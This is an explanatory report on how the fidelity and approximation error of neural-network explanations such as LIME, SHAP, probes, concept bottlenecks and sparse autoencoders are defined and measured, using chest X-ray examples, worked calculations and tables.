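# Fidelity and approximation error in explanations of neural networks

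## What does an explanation of a neural network approximate?

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable constants, called weights, which a training procedure sets by fitting the function to examples. Large networks have millions or billions of weights, and nobody can tell from reading them why a network gave a particular answer. An explanation is therefore usually a simpler substitute for the network, such as a short decision tree or a list of named findings. Because the substitute is simpler, it differs from the network somewhere. The size of that difference is the explanation's approximation error, and the explanation's fidelity is how closely its predictions match the network's.

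The examples below mostly concern a network that classifies chest X-rays. *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan, 2026) describes models for this kind of task. They take an image of 299 by 299 pixels and return a probability for each of six labels: pneumonia, pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), cardiac failure, suspicious malignancy, and no relevant finding. A doctor deciding whether to act on such a probability would want to know what it is based on.

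### The network and its weights

A neural network is a function f that maps an input x to an output. In the basic design, f works in layers. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's vector by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each entry, and applies a simple fixed function σ, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. In symbols, aₖ = σ(Wₖaₖ₋₁ + bₖ), where a₀ is the input x and the last layer gives the output. The vector aₖ is the activation, or representation, of layer k for that input.

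The full list of weights describes f with zero error, but it is useless as an explanation. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, illustrate this with two versions of a photograph of a lion, one as a picture and one as a page of hexadecimal code. The code holds more information, but only the picture would warn a person of the danger. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, observe that even a weighted sum stops being understandable once hundreds or thousands of features contribute to it, although a user can inspect every weight. They also concede that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is the complete description of the model.

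Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, defines an explanation of a model f as a function g, with the same kinds of input and output, that approximates f and that humans can interpret by some criterion. These two requirements are in tension, and Rao proves that a g much simpler than f must differ from it on some inputs. Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, ask for high fidelity only on a suitable region of inputs. Both definitions fit a substitute model that imitates the network's outputs, but much of what researchers call explanation approximates something else.

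### Four kinds of stand-in

A surrogate is a simpler model fitted to the network's outputs, either across all inputs (a global surrogate) or only near one input (a local surrogate). Local surrogates are more common for images. LIME, a local method from Ribeiro and colleagues, greys out random patches of the image, records how the network's score changes, and fits a weighted sum to the results. On a chest X-ray, it might mark a patch near the base of the lung that raised the pneumonia score and one beside the heart that lowered it. The surrogate depends only on the network's outputs, so two networks with the same outputs would get the same surrogate even if they computed those outputs differently.

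A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from the activations of one layer, leaving the network itself unchanged. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers placed at different points. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) fitted linear probes for sex, age group and self-reported race to the outputs of image encoders, which are networks that turn an X-ray into a vector. Clinicians cannot see race on a chest X-ray, so a probe that predicts it shows that the vector contains information a doctor would not have looked for. It does not show whether the diagnosis depends on that information. A probe's failure is also ambiguous, because the information may be missing or the probe may be too simple to extract it.

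Surrogates and probes are post-hoc explanations, fitted to a finished network. A concept bottleneck model has a built-in explanation, which approximates the route from input to output. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, train a network to predict a set of human-specified concepts and then compute its answer from those predictions alone. Their knee X-ray task uses ten clinical concepts, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. Rafferty and colleagues use eleven concepts for chest X-rays. For one test film that a radiologist had reported as "hilar mass", meaning a mass at the root of the lung, their model gave the label "suspicious malignancy" and supported it, much as a colleague might, with two concepts, a mass and an irregular hilum or mediastinum.

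In this third case the concepts are a stage of the network itself, so there is no second function whose output could disagree with the network's. The approximation lies in how well each concept's name describes its value. A number labelled "mass" may fail to track whether there is a mass, and it may also carry other information, which is called leakage. Koh and colleagues measured the first problem on the knee films. The root-mean-square error of the predicted concepts was about 0.53 for their bottleneck models, compared with 0.68 when they used linear probes to read the same concepts from an ordinary network.

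Sparse autoencoders approximate the activations themselves. They start from the hope that an activation vector, hard to read entry by entry, is roughly a sum of a few meaningful directions out of a large dictionary:

a ≈ â = b + s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + … + sₘdₘ

The d's are directions learned from many activations, b is a constant vector, and nearly all the coefficients s are zero for any one input. The remainder a − â is the error. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies the method to image networks, using the vectors that one layer computes for small patches of a picture. A doctor would get a short list of active features and have to work out what each one stands for, for instance by looking at the films that activate it most. In *Mammo-SAE*, Nakka (2025) found features in a mammogram network whose strongest responses often fell on clinically relevant regions,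 such as masses, as well as several confounding factors that influenced the network's decisions.

How much an explanation leaves out depends on what is measured. For medical image encoders, *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) reports that reconstructions reproduce up to 94.1% of the variation in the original vectors, and that ten features are enough to recover 87.8% of performance on later tasks. The first figure measures closeness between vectors and the second measures usefulness, so neither can be used in place of the other.

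### Where the methods came from

Researchers were extracting rules from trained networks by the late 1980s. Some of the early methods assumed that each internal unit behaved like an on-off switch, and they tended to produce rule sets too complicated to follow. In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* dropped this assumption. Their algorithm, TREPAN, uses the network as an oracle. It generates inputs, records the network's classification of each, and grows a decision tree from these labels. The trees in their experiments had at most 15 branching points. In 2016, LIME applied the same idea to single predictions.

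Alain and Bengio proposed their linear probes in the same year, though Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, list similar studies of language representations from 2015. Concept bottlenecks were in use before they had that name. Koh and colleagues cite systems from 2009 for recognising faces and identifying animals, which ordinary networks soon surpassed in accuracy. In 2020 Koh and colleagues showed, among other things, that a bottleneck model could lose little or no accuracy. Their best bottleneck models had a grading error of 0.418 on the knee films, against 0.441 for a standard network, although the standard network was still more accurate at identifying birds. Sparse autoencoders grew out of work on sparse coding in the 1990s, and by mid-2024, according to Barez and colleagues, researchers were applying them to language models with billions of weights.

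### Error as a distance

To say that an explanation g is "close" to a network f, one has to choose a distance between two outputs, choose the inputs on which to compare them, and decide whether to report the average distance or the largest. Rao writes the two options as

average error = E[d(f(x), g(x))], with x drawn from a distribution D

worst-case error = the largest value (strictly, the supremum) of d(f(x), g(x)) over all inputs x

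where d is the distance. Each choice can change the verdict.

In an invented example, a network gives a high probability of pneumothorax whenever part of the chest lacks the usual lung markings, and also whenever a chest drain is visible. Doctors insert a drain to let the air out, so it appears on films of patients already diagnosed with pneumothorax. A surrogate uses only the lung markings. The two agree exactly on all but ten of 10,000 films. In those ten, the lung has re-expanded but the drain is still in place, so the network gives 0.95 and the surrogate gives 0.05. With the absolute difference as the distance, the average error is 10 × 0.90 / 10,000 = 0.0009, while the worst-case error is 0.90, a thousand times as large.

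In a ward where one film in five looks like those ten, the average error becomes 0.18, even though neither function has changed. An average error therefore means little unless we know which inputs it covers.

The choice of distance measure also matters, though less dramatically. If the network outputs 0.51 and the surrogate 0.49, the absolute difference is a negligible 0.02. But with a cut-off of 0.5 they give opposite diagnoses, so a score that counts matching labels would count this case as a mismatch.

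As Rao shows, the average error can never exceed the worst-case error, so a guarantee about the worst case also covers the average. A small average does not guarantee a small worst case, as in the example of the ten films. It does limit how common large errors can be. If the average is 0.0009, at most one film in a thousand can be off by 0.90 or more, by Markov's inequality. But it puts no useful limit on the size of the errors on those films, and testing may miss them. If one film in a thousand has such an error, a random test set of 1,000 films will include none of them about 37% of the time.

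Three further quantities come up throughout the literature. R-squared rescales the average squared error by how much the network's output varies:

R² = 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x))

A value of 1 means a perfect match, 0 means that g does no better than always guessing the network's average output, and a negative value means it does worse. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. A yes-or-no label has at most one bit of entropy, and a label for pneumothorax has about 0.29 bits if 5% of films show one. Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable, such as an activation, reduces uncertainty about another, such as the diagnosis.

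The mutual information between a layer's activation and the label can't increase with depth, because each layer computes its activation only from the previous one. But Alain and Bengio found that linear probes predicted the label more accurately from deeper layers. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probe's error fell from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% at the last layer they list. Later layers make the information about the label easier for a linear classifier to use, without adding to it.

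### Fidelity, accuracy, faithfulness and plausibility

The distances so far all compare an explanation with the network, whereas accuracy compares predictions with the correct answers. Craven and Shavlik measured both accuracy, the percentage of test cases that a tree classified correctly, and fidelity, the percentage on which it agreed with the network. For heart disease, the network was right on 84.5% of cases, and the tree was right on 81.8% and agreed with the network on 94.1%. On a task of recognising promoters (stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins), the tree was right more often, at 87.6%, than it agreed with the network, at 85.7%. Because there are only two possible answers, the tree and the network disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong, so the figures imply that the tree was right and the network wrong on nearly 6% of the cases. Those cases raise the tree's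 accuracy but lower its fidelity as an explanation.

A surrogate can also match a network more closely than it matches the data. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted a linear surrogate to a network that predicts medical insurance costs. The surrogate's R² was 0.92 against the network's predictions but only 0.67 against the actual costs, lower than the 0.78 of a linear model fitted directly to the data.

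Faithfulness is stronger than fidelity because it requires the explanation to reflect how the network actually reaches its output. Usage varies, and Ribeiro and colleagues call an explanation "locally faithful" when it behaves like the model near one input, which this report calls fidelity. The distinction matters because, as Barez and colleagues point out, two models with identical inputs and outputs may carry out radically different computations. In the invented case above, the surrogate matches the network's label on 99.9% of the films but leaves out the drain, which is half of the mechanism. Removing the ten awkward films from the test set would make the surrogate's fidelity perfect, but it would still leave out the drain.

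A radiologist would also find that surrogate plausible, meaning that it matches what people expect. Doctors expect a diagnosis of pneumothorax to rest on absent lung markings, and the table of associations that a radiologist drew up for Rafferty and colleagues rates the link as strong. But plausibility is a poor guide to an explanation's other qualities. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a useful explanation that looked absurd because the classifier was at fault. The classifier separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism and was right on 94% of held-out examples, but LIME traced one of its predictions to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject.

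Barez and colleagues complain that researchers often validate interpretability methods by intuitive plausibility instead of rigorous testing. Even a careful numerical score can have this weakness. Rafferty and colleagues score an explanation by how much its concepts overlap with those in the radiologist's report. One of the models they compare feeds its concepts to a decision tree, but chooses the two it shows the doctor by predicted probability alone, whether or not the tree used them. Such an explanation can match the report perfectly and still name a finding that played no part in the model's diagnosis.

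## How is the fidelity of a surrogate model measured?

Researchers usually measure the fidelity of a local surrogate on artificial inputs, which they make by altering the input being explained. They often generate the inputs for fitting the surrogate in the same way. Fidelity scores are hard to interpret without knowing how the surrogate was fitted. LIME is the natural starting point because many later methods follow its procedure and change only the sampling, the weighting or the type of surrogate.

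### How LIME fits a surrogate

The patches that LIME greys out on a chest film are superpixels, groups of similar neighbouring pixels. LIME represents the film as a list x′ of ones, one per patch. Changing a one to a zero stands for greying out that patch, so every list z′ of ones and zeros corresponds to an altered film z. (For a text, the entries stand for words.) LIME then takes four steps:

1. It chooses at random how many patches to keep, and which ones, and repeats this until it has N altered films.
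2. It runs the network on each altered film and records the output f(z).
3. It gives each film a weight πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is the distance from the original and σ, the kernel width, sets how quickly the weight falls off.
4. It fits a weighted sum g(z′) = w·z′ in which at most K patches have a nonzero coefficient.

Ribeiro and colleagues define the explanation as the g that minimises

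L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The loss L adds up the squared disagreements over the samples, giving nearer samples more weight. Ω penalizes complexity. For a decision tree, it might be the depth. For the weighted sum, it is zero up to K nonzero coefficients and infinite beyond that, so K is a hard limit. Finding the best K patches is intractable, so LIME selects K of them with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes small coefficients to exactly zero, and then refits those K by least squares. Most of the running time is spent querying the network. In 2016, explaining one prediction of Google's image network Inception took about ten minutes.

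The choice of patches limits what the surrogate can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro". The model responds to the tone of the whole picture, which a list of present and absent patches cannot represent.

Tables of numbers, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, have no patches to grey out, so LIME changes the numbers. Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, say that it draws samples from a normal distribution with the mean and spread of the whole dataset, regardless of x, and relies on the weights to make the fit local. Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi (2021), in *To trust or not to trust an explanation*, describe the samples as centred on x. Both give the default kernel width as 0.75 times the square root of the number of features. These two careful accounts of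 LIME disagree about which inputs count as the neighbourhood, so any score over "the neighbourhood" is ambiguous too.

### The scores in use

Ribeiro and colleagues suggested estimating how well g fits the samples and showing the estimate to the user, but they didn't settle on a standard score. In their experiments, they took classifiers that use at most ten known features for any prediction and measured what share of those features LIME recovered, which was over 90% on average. That test needs a classifier that is already understood, so for real networks later researchers have mostly compared the surrogate's outputs with the network's.

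The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of inputs to which the surrogate and the network give the same label, which Craven and Shavlik reported for their trees. Around a single input, a useless surrogate can score well on this measure. If a network finds no pneumothorax on 95 of 100 altered versions of a chest X-ray, a surrogate that always answers "no" agrees with it 95% of the time. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) avoid this problem in *Understanding surrogate explanations* by also reporting the true-positive rate and the true-negative rate, which are the agreement rates among the network's positives and among its negatives. The surrogate that always answers "no" would score 0 on the first and 1 on the second. Amparore and colleagues use the F1 score, which combines the share of the network's positives that the surrogate finds with the share of the surrogate's positives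 that the network also labels positive.

Laugel and colleagues use AUC, the probability that the surrogate ranks a random positive sample above a random negative one. AUC depends only on the order of the outputs, so adding 0.3 to every output doesn't change it. None of these label-based scores measures how far apart two outputs are, so a network output of 0.99 and a surrogate output of 0.51 count as agreement.

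For numerical outputs, the usual score is the root-mean-square error over m samples:

RMSE = √( Σ (f(zᵢ) − g(zᵢ))² / m )

The RMSE is easy to read because it has the same units as the output, but it has no built-in baseline for judging whether an error is large. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, compute it on 50,000 fresh samples around each input. For a neural network trained on a wine dataset, LIME's average RMSE in predicted probability was 0.064 at the narrowest kernel width they tried and 0.811 at the widest. Always predicting 0.5 would give an RMSE of at most 0.5, so at the widest setting LIME's surrogates were, on average, less accurate than a constant prediction.

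R-squared (R²) compares the surrogate with a constant guess. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) use it as their fidelity score in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) also uses it in its experiments, and treats an R² near 0 as a sign that the explanation is unreliable. That is usually fair, but not when the network's output hardly changes. If the output varies by only 0.001 across the altered films, a surrogate that gives every patch a coefficient of zero has an R² of 0 and an RMSE of 0.001, yet it correctly shows that none of these patches matters much here.

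A weighted R² lets near samples count for more, as LIME's loss does:

R²_w = 1 − Σ wᵢ (f(zᵢ) − g(zᵢ))² / Σ wᵢ (f(zᵢ) − f̄_w)²

where f̄_w is the weighted average of the network's outputs. With LIME's kernel, a sample at distance σ has about 3,000 times the weight of one at distance 3σ. A score that nominally covers thousands of samples may therefore rest on a handful. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026) applies this score to systems that produce text or edit images. Their outputs are not single numbers, so the surrogate predicts a similarity instead. For image editing this comes from comparing the vectors that an image encoder computes. A high R²_w then means that the surrogate predicts how far the result moves when the user changes the prompt. The picture could have changed in any number of ways at that distance.

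For a network that outputs probabilities for several classes, Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025), in *EXPLAINREDUCE*, use the squared Hellinger distance between the network's probabilities p and the surrogate's q:

H² = ½ Σ (√p_c − √q_c)², summed over the classes c

The squared Hellinger distance between the network's and the surrogate's predicted probabilities runs from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they completely disagree. It gives more weight to differences near 0 or 1. With two classes, a gap between 0.01 and 0.06 gives a distance nearly nine times as large as a gap between 0.50 and 0.55. This makes it useful for rare diagnoses, where a sixfold change in risk matters even if both probabilities are small. But the distance doesn't show which class the surrogate overrated, and it requires valid probabilities. A surrogate that outputs an ordinary weighted sum can produce values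 such as 1.3 or −0.2, and the distance uses square roots, which aren't real for negative numbers.

Any of these scores overstates fidelity if it is computed on the same samples used to fit the surrogate, because a surrogate with enough coefficients can reproduce those samples exactly. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* includes a version of R²_w that corrects for the number of features. *ABLE* (2025) addresses the problem more directly by fitting the local surrogate on one part of the neighbourhood and evaluating it on another.

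### The same slope with different scores

Even on fresh samples, the score depends heavily on the region. Let the network compute f(x) = x², and explain it at x = 1, where its output is 1. Draw samples uniformly within a radius r of that point and fit the best straight line, counting all samples equally. With u = x − 1, the function is 1 + 2u + u². A line can match 1 + 2u exactly. Because u² is symmetric around u = 0, no slope helps with it, and the line can do no better than replace it by its average, r²/3. The best line is therefore

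g = 1 + r²/3 + 2u

The leftover error, u² − r²/3, has a variance of 4r⁴/45, and the variance of f itself is 4r²/3 + 4r⁴/45. This gives

R² = 1/(1 + r²/15) and RMSE = 2r²/(3√5) ≈ 0.30 r²

| Radius r | R² of best line | RMSE of best line | Best line at x = 1 | R² of tangent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.07 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.30 | 1.33 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 2.68 | 4.00 | 0.16 |

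Each best line has a slope of 2, which is also the true slope of x² at x = 1. Someone who reads only the slope, as most users of LIME do, would get the same explanation whether R² was 0.98 or 0.63. R² falls because x² bends more over a longer stretch. Eshbaugh uses R² as a "linearity score" that measures how much of a network's behaviour a linear model can capture, so a low score reflects the network as much as the explanation.

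This makes some published comparisons hard to interpret. *ABLE* grades each competing method on a neighbourhood drawn by that method's own sampling procedure. A method that samples closer to x would score higher for that reason alone. Shrestha and colleagues grade all methods on one distribution at each kernel width, which is fairer, though their own method draws its training samples from that distribution. Their method's RMSE there is on average 64.8% lower than LIME's. Amparore and colleagues point out that LIME can benefit in the same way. Scoring fidelity on LIME's own kind of neighbourhood measures the quantity that LIME minimises, so it may favour LIME over methods with a different aim.

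### Matching the network at the input itself

The fourth column of the table shows how well the line fits at the point it is meant to explain, which neither R² nor RMSE shows. At r = 1 the line has an R² of 0.94, but it gives 1.33 at that point instead of 1. At r = 3 it gives 4. If outputs above 2 counted as positive, the explanation at r = 3 would be for the wrong label.

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, require a surrogate to satisfy w·x = f(x), a condition they call anchoring. In one of their examples, a model sets a loan applicant's interest rate at 8%. The explanation attributes −3 percentage points to a low debt ratio and +11 to a short credit history, which add up to 8%. Without anchoring, the parts might add up to 12%, and the explanation would not account for the rate the applicant was offered.

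Anchoring can reduce fidelity. In the x² example, the best anchored line is the tangent at x = 1, and its R² drops to 0.16 at r = 3 (last column of the table). The tangent matches the curve's value and slope at the explained point but runs below the curve everywhere else. Koriche and colleagues found the same tradeoff in their experiments. LIME systematically failed to match the model at x, but it sometimes had a lower fidelity error than their anchored surrogates, which they attribute to LIME not being required to match the model there. They prefer to judge explanations by relevance error, which measures how much the model's output varies among inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent to x. They can bound this error in terms of fidelity error.

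A separate score for the match at x avoids having to choose one requirement over the other. Amparore and colleagues define local concordance as

max(0, 1 − |f(x) − g(x)|)

For the x² lines it is 0.67 at r = 1 and 0 at r = 3. SHAP divides a prediction among the features by averaging each one's effect over many combinations of the others. In theory, these contributions add up to the prediction. But users seldom want to see every feature, and the sum of only the largest few contributions can differ from the prediction. LIME doesn't guarantee that its contributions add up to the prediction, even with every feature included.

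A surrogate can also match well at x and poorly around it, so a user who wants both properties needs to measure both local concordance and local fidelity. *REVEL Framework to measure Local Linear Explanations for black-box models* (2022) reports that, in tests on image networks, SHAP's local concordance was comparable to LIME's at the three narrowest kernel widths tried, but its local fidelity was worse than LIME's at the widest of those three.

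### How large should the region be?

In an experiment by Laugel and colleagues, LIME's surrogates were significantly less faithful close to the input being explained than over a wider area, although a local surrogate would be expected to be most accurate near its input. The data formed two interlocking crescents in the plane, known as half-moons, and the classifier was a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote. They fitted LIME once for each of three chosen points, then measured the surrogate's AUC inside circles of increasing radius around that point.

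LIME's boundaries between the two classes help to explain this. They had similar slopes for all three points, although the forest's own boundary ran in different directions near them. LIME had sampled the whole input space, and the distance weights were too weak to stop the overall shape of the data from dominating the fit. As a result, features that matter everywhere masked those that matter only near x.

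The x² example behaves similarly if the line is graded over a smaller radius than it was fitted on. The line fitted at r = 3 has an R² of 0.63 over its own region, but within half a unit of x = 1 it is almost three units too high throughout, and its R² there is about −24. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos average R² over all the points they explain, and one such value would bring the average of 24 perfect scores down to about zero. An AUC based on the line's outputs would still be perfect within that half unit, because the line rises wherever the curve does. The low AUC on the half-moons therefore points to a more serious fault than a constant offset, because the surrogate had the direction wrong.

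To address this, Laugel and colleagues search outwards from x for the nearest input that the classifier labels differently, then sample in a ball around that point. On a dataset of credit-card customers, this raised the average AUC near the explained input from 0.67 to 0.85, while narrowing LIME's kernel raised it only to 0.70. They also warn against measuring fidelity in too small a region around x, because if the region doesn't reach the decision boundary, every sample in it has the same label and AUC is undefined.

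Poyiadzi and colleagues also used half-moons, this time with a neural network, and found that fidelity generally fell as the radius grew. This is compatible with the result of Laugel and colleagues, who kept one surrogate and changed only the circle in which they evaluated it. Poyiadzi and colleagues fitted a new surrogate in every circle, and a straight boundary fits a small piece of a curve better than a large one. The radius of a fidelity score is therefore hard to interpret unless the author says whether the surrogate was refitted when the radius changed.

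Poyiadzi and colleagues treat the size of the region as a third quantity, coverage, which trades off against fidelity and complexity. In a toy example, a decision tree with seven leaves matched a black box on 92% of a grid covering the whole input space. Within a smaller region, a tree of that size could do at least as well, or a smaller tree could reach the same 92%. The best fidelity available at each level of complexity forms a curve called a Pareto frontier, and shrinking the region improves fidelity along the whole curve. However, it also makes the explanation less useful. In the x² example, reducing r can bring R² as close to 1 as anyone likes, but the line then describes almost nothing beyond the point itself.

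The radius can also change the explanation's meaning. As the circle shrank in the half-moons experiment, the coefficient of the first feature went from positive to negative, so raising this feature would appear to favour a class at one radius and count against it at another. To see how much of this was chance, Poyiadzi and colleagues fitted 500 surrogates at each radius, each on a new draw of 200 samples. A coefficient still changed sign as the radius varied. They recommend showing users the surrogates for a range of radii rather than searching for a single correct one. The experiment used two-dimensional toy data, so a person can look at the boundary and see why the sign changes. Nobody can do this for a chest X-ray divided into fifty patches, so the advice is more useful there but also harder to follow.

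### Scoring a set of explanations

If each of a thousand films has its own local surrogate, there are too many surrogates to read. ExplainReduce, a method by Seppäläinen and colleagues, picks a few of them, called proxies, that together imitate the network. Its "fidelity" is the average loss between the network's output and that of the surrogate assigned to each input. Lower fidelity is therefore better, which Seppäläinen and colleagues call somewhat paradoxical. The loss is squared error for numerical predictions and squared Hellinger distance for class probabilities.

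ExplainReduce's second measure, instability, is the average loss when each surrogate is applied to the five data points nearest to the one it explains. Despite its name, this also measures fidelity, over a slightly larger region made of real data. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos instead measure stability by running the explanation method repeatedly on one input and comparing the directions of the resulting coefficient vectors. A method could return different coefficients on every run and still have low instability in ExplainReduce's sense, as long as each resulting surrogate predicted the neighbours correctly.

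On several of the twelve datasets tested, as few as five proxies, selected from 500 surrogates, matched or beat the fidelity of the full set on unseen inputs. For an unseen input, the procedure uses the surrogate of the nearest training example, and a surrogate fitted to one example may not carry over well. The proxies were chosen because they work for many examples, so they probably carry over better.

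Coverage here means the share of inputs for which at least one proxy comes within a fixed error tolerance of the network, which differs from its meaning in Poyiadzi and colleagues' work. This is a generous test, since a proxy that happens to come close enough to the network's output for one film counts as explaining it, whatever its coefficients. Coverage and average loss can favour different explanations. On Adult, a standard dataset for predicting income, a single linear model for all inputs had a lower average loss on unseen people than the full sets of local surrogates, but it covered only about 60% of the data points. On the training data, the local surrogates did better by both measures.

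## Why do local surrogates misdescribe the network?

A local surrogate may misdescribe the network because it is too simple, because its description of the input leaves out something the network uses, or because it was fitted to the wrong region or to too few samples. A poor fidelity score doesn't show which of these problems is the cause, and drawing more samples helps only with the last.

### A sum cannot express a combination

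Suppose a network reports pneumothorax only when a film shows both missing lung markings (x₁ = 1) and a visible lung edge (x₂ = 1). Its output is f = x₁ AND x₂, which is 1 at (1,1) and 0 everywhere else. Any surrogate g that adds up one contribution per finding must be wrong on at least one of the four inputs, because g(1,1) + g(0,0) always equals g(1,0) + g(0,1), while for the network the first total is 1 and the second is 0.

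SHAP produces a surrogate of this kind. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, write it in the same form as LIME's:

g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + … + φ_M z′_M

Each z′ᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. The explanations must have three properties. Local accuracy means that g equals f(x) when every feature is present, which is the anchoring condition again. Missingness means that a feature absent from the original input has a φ of 0. Consistency means that if a feature's effect is at least as large in one model as in another, whichever other features are present, its φ must be at least as large too. Only the Shapley values of game theory satisfy all three.

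Lundberg and Lee also show that a weighted regression like LIME's will find these values, provided it weights each combination of features by

π(z′) = (M − 1) / (C(M,k) · k · (M − k))

where k is the number of features present and C(M,k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of M. When k is 0 or M the denominator is zero and the weight is infinite. The surrogate must therefore match the network exactly on the full input and on the empty one.

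Computing an attribution requires choosing what the network receives in place of an absent feature. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists several options, the simplest being a fixed baseline such as all zeros. With that baseline, explaining the AND network at (1,1) gives φ₀ = 0 and φ₁ + φ₂ = 1. The two remaining inputs, (1,0) and (0,1), each have weight ½, so the regression minimises ½φ₁² + ½φ₂² under that constraint and assigns 0.5 to each feature.

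| Input | AND | OR | SHAP surrogate (for either) | Best sum for AND, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 |
| (1,0) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| (0,1) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| (1,1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

At (1,0) the surrogate predicts 0.5, but the network outputs 0. A network that computes OR would get the same explanation at (1,1), even though removing one finding leaves its output at 1. The values add up exactly in both cases, but a doctor couldn't tell from them what would happen if the lung edge were not visible. Matching the network at (1,1) also makes the overall fit worse. The sum that best fits all four inputs misses each by 0.25, whereas SHAP's sum is exact on two and misses the other two by 0.5, which doubles the mean squared error from 0.0625 to 0.125.

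The credit each finding gets depends on the baseline. If the baseline is (1,0), the first finding is the same in the baseline and the film, so the second gets all the credit. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method makes such assumptions. They cite Krishna and colleagues' comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

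### What the encoding discards

A surrogate can also fail because of the features it works with. Lundberg and Lee note that LIME switches off a word in a text by setting its count to zero. In a radiology report that reads "No effusion. No pneumothorax.", this deletes both uses of "no", so the resulting coefficient can't show how much each one contributed. The encoding does less harm when the model is simple. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) derives LIME's coefficients for large samples and finds them meaningful for linear models and simple decision trees.

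With images, a local surrogate loses information by giving each patch a single coefficient. According to *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021), for smooth models this coefficient is close to the sum of the integrated gradients of the patch's pixels, which add up the network's gradient along a path from a baseline image to the real one. If an edge in a patch raises the pneumothorax score by 0.3 and a blood vessel in the same patch lowers it by 0.3, the coefficient will be about zero, as it would be for a patch that has no effect on the score.

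For tabular data, LIME divides each feature into bins, by default four with a quarter of the data in each. The surrogate receives only a one or a zero per feature, for whether a sample falls in the same bin as x. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) analysed a simplified version of this procedure, and *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) extended the analysis to the default code. They show that two patients who share all their bins get the same surrogate, apart from sampling noise. If the network gives those patients different risks, the surrogate can't match both. Two nearly identical patients on either side of a bin's edge may also get quite different explanations.

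A local surrogate can misdescribe a network even when the network is itself a weighted sum, so the surrogate's simplicity can't be the cause. Garreau and von Luxburg found that in a simplified version of LIME, the surrogate's error at the input x being explained generally stays away from zero, however many samples LIME draws.

The number of bins matters as well. For a linear network with slope λ on some feature, Garreau and von Luxburg show that default LIME's coefficient approaches

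λ × (average sample in x's bin − mean of the other bins' averages)

If a feature is spread evenly from −10 to 10 and a patient's value is 0.5, the coefficient depends on the number of bins. With four bins, the values in the patient's bin average 2.5 and those in the other three average −0.83, so the coefficient is 3.33λ. With five bins, both averages are 0, so the coefficient is 0. In an experiment with ten such features, going from four bins to five brought all ten coefficients close to zero.

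Garreau and von Luxburg consider this a defect, since the network hasn't changed. But the zero is the better of the two answers, because it is much closer than 3.33λ to SHAP's value. For a linear model with independent features, that value is λ times the distance from the feature's mean, which is 0.5λ here. The zero is misleading if a user takes it to mean that the network ignores the feature.

### A kernel width that hides a feature

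In the simplified version, samples come from a normal distribution with mean μⱼ and standard deviation s, and each sample z has the weight exp(−‖z − x‖²/2ν²), where ν is the kernel width. For a linear network with slope aⱼ on feature j, Garreau and von Luxburg prove that LIME's coefficient approaches

βⱼ = −aⱼθⱼ / (αⱼ(1 − αⱼ))

Here αⱼ is the weighted share of samples that fall in x's bin, and θⱼ depends on where the bin's two edges lie relative to the centre of the weighted samples. The formula simplifies to aⱼ times the amount by which feature j's weighted average inside the bin exceeds its weighted average outside. A feature that doesn't affect the network's output has aⱼ = 0, so it correctly gets a coefficient of zero.

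Unfortunately, the difference can also be zero when aⱼ isn't. This happens when the weighted samples are centred exactly on the middle of the bin. If the bin runs from q₋ to q₊, the width that causes it is

ν² = s² · (2xⱼ − q₋ − q₊) / (q₋ + q₊ − 2μⱼ)

whenever the right-hand side is positive. For example, let the samples have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, let the slope be 1, and explain an input with xⱼ = 0.5. Its quartile bin runs from 0 to 0.674.

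| Kernel width ν | LIME's coefficient | True slope |
|---|---|---|
| very large | 0.43 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 1 |
| 0.69 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | −0.11 | 1 |

In the last row, LIME reports a negative effect for a feature that raises the prediction. The value 0.5 lies above the middle of its bin, and a narrow kernel concentrates the weight around it. Most of the weight outside the bin therefore lies above it, where the network's output is higher, so being inside the bin is associated with a lower output.

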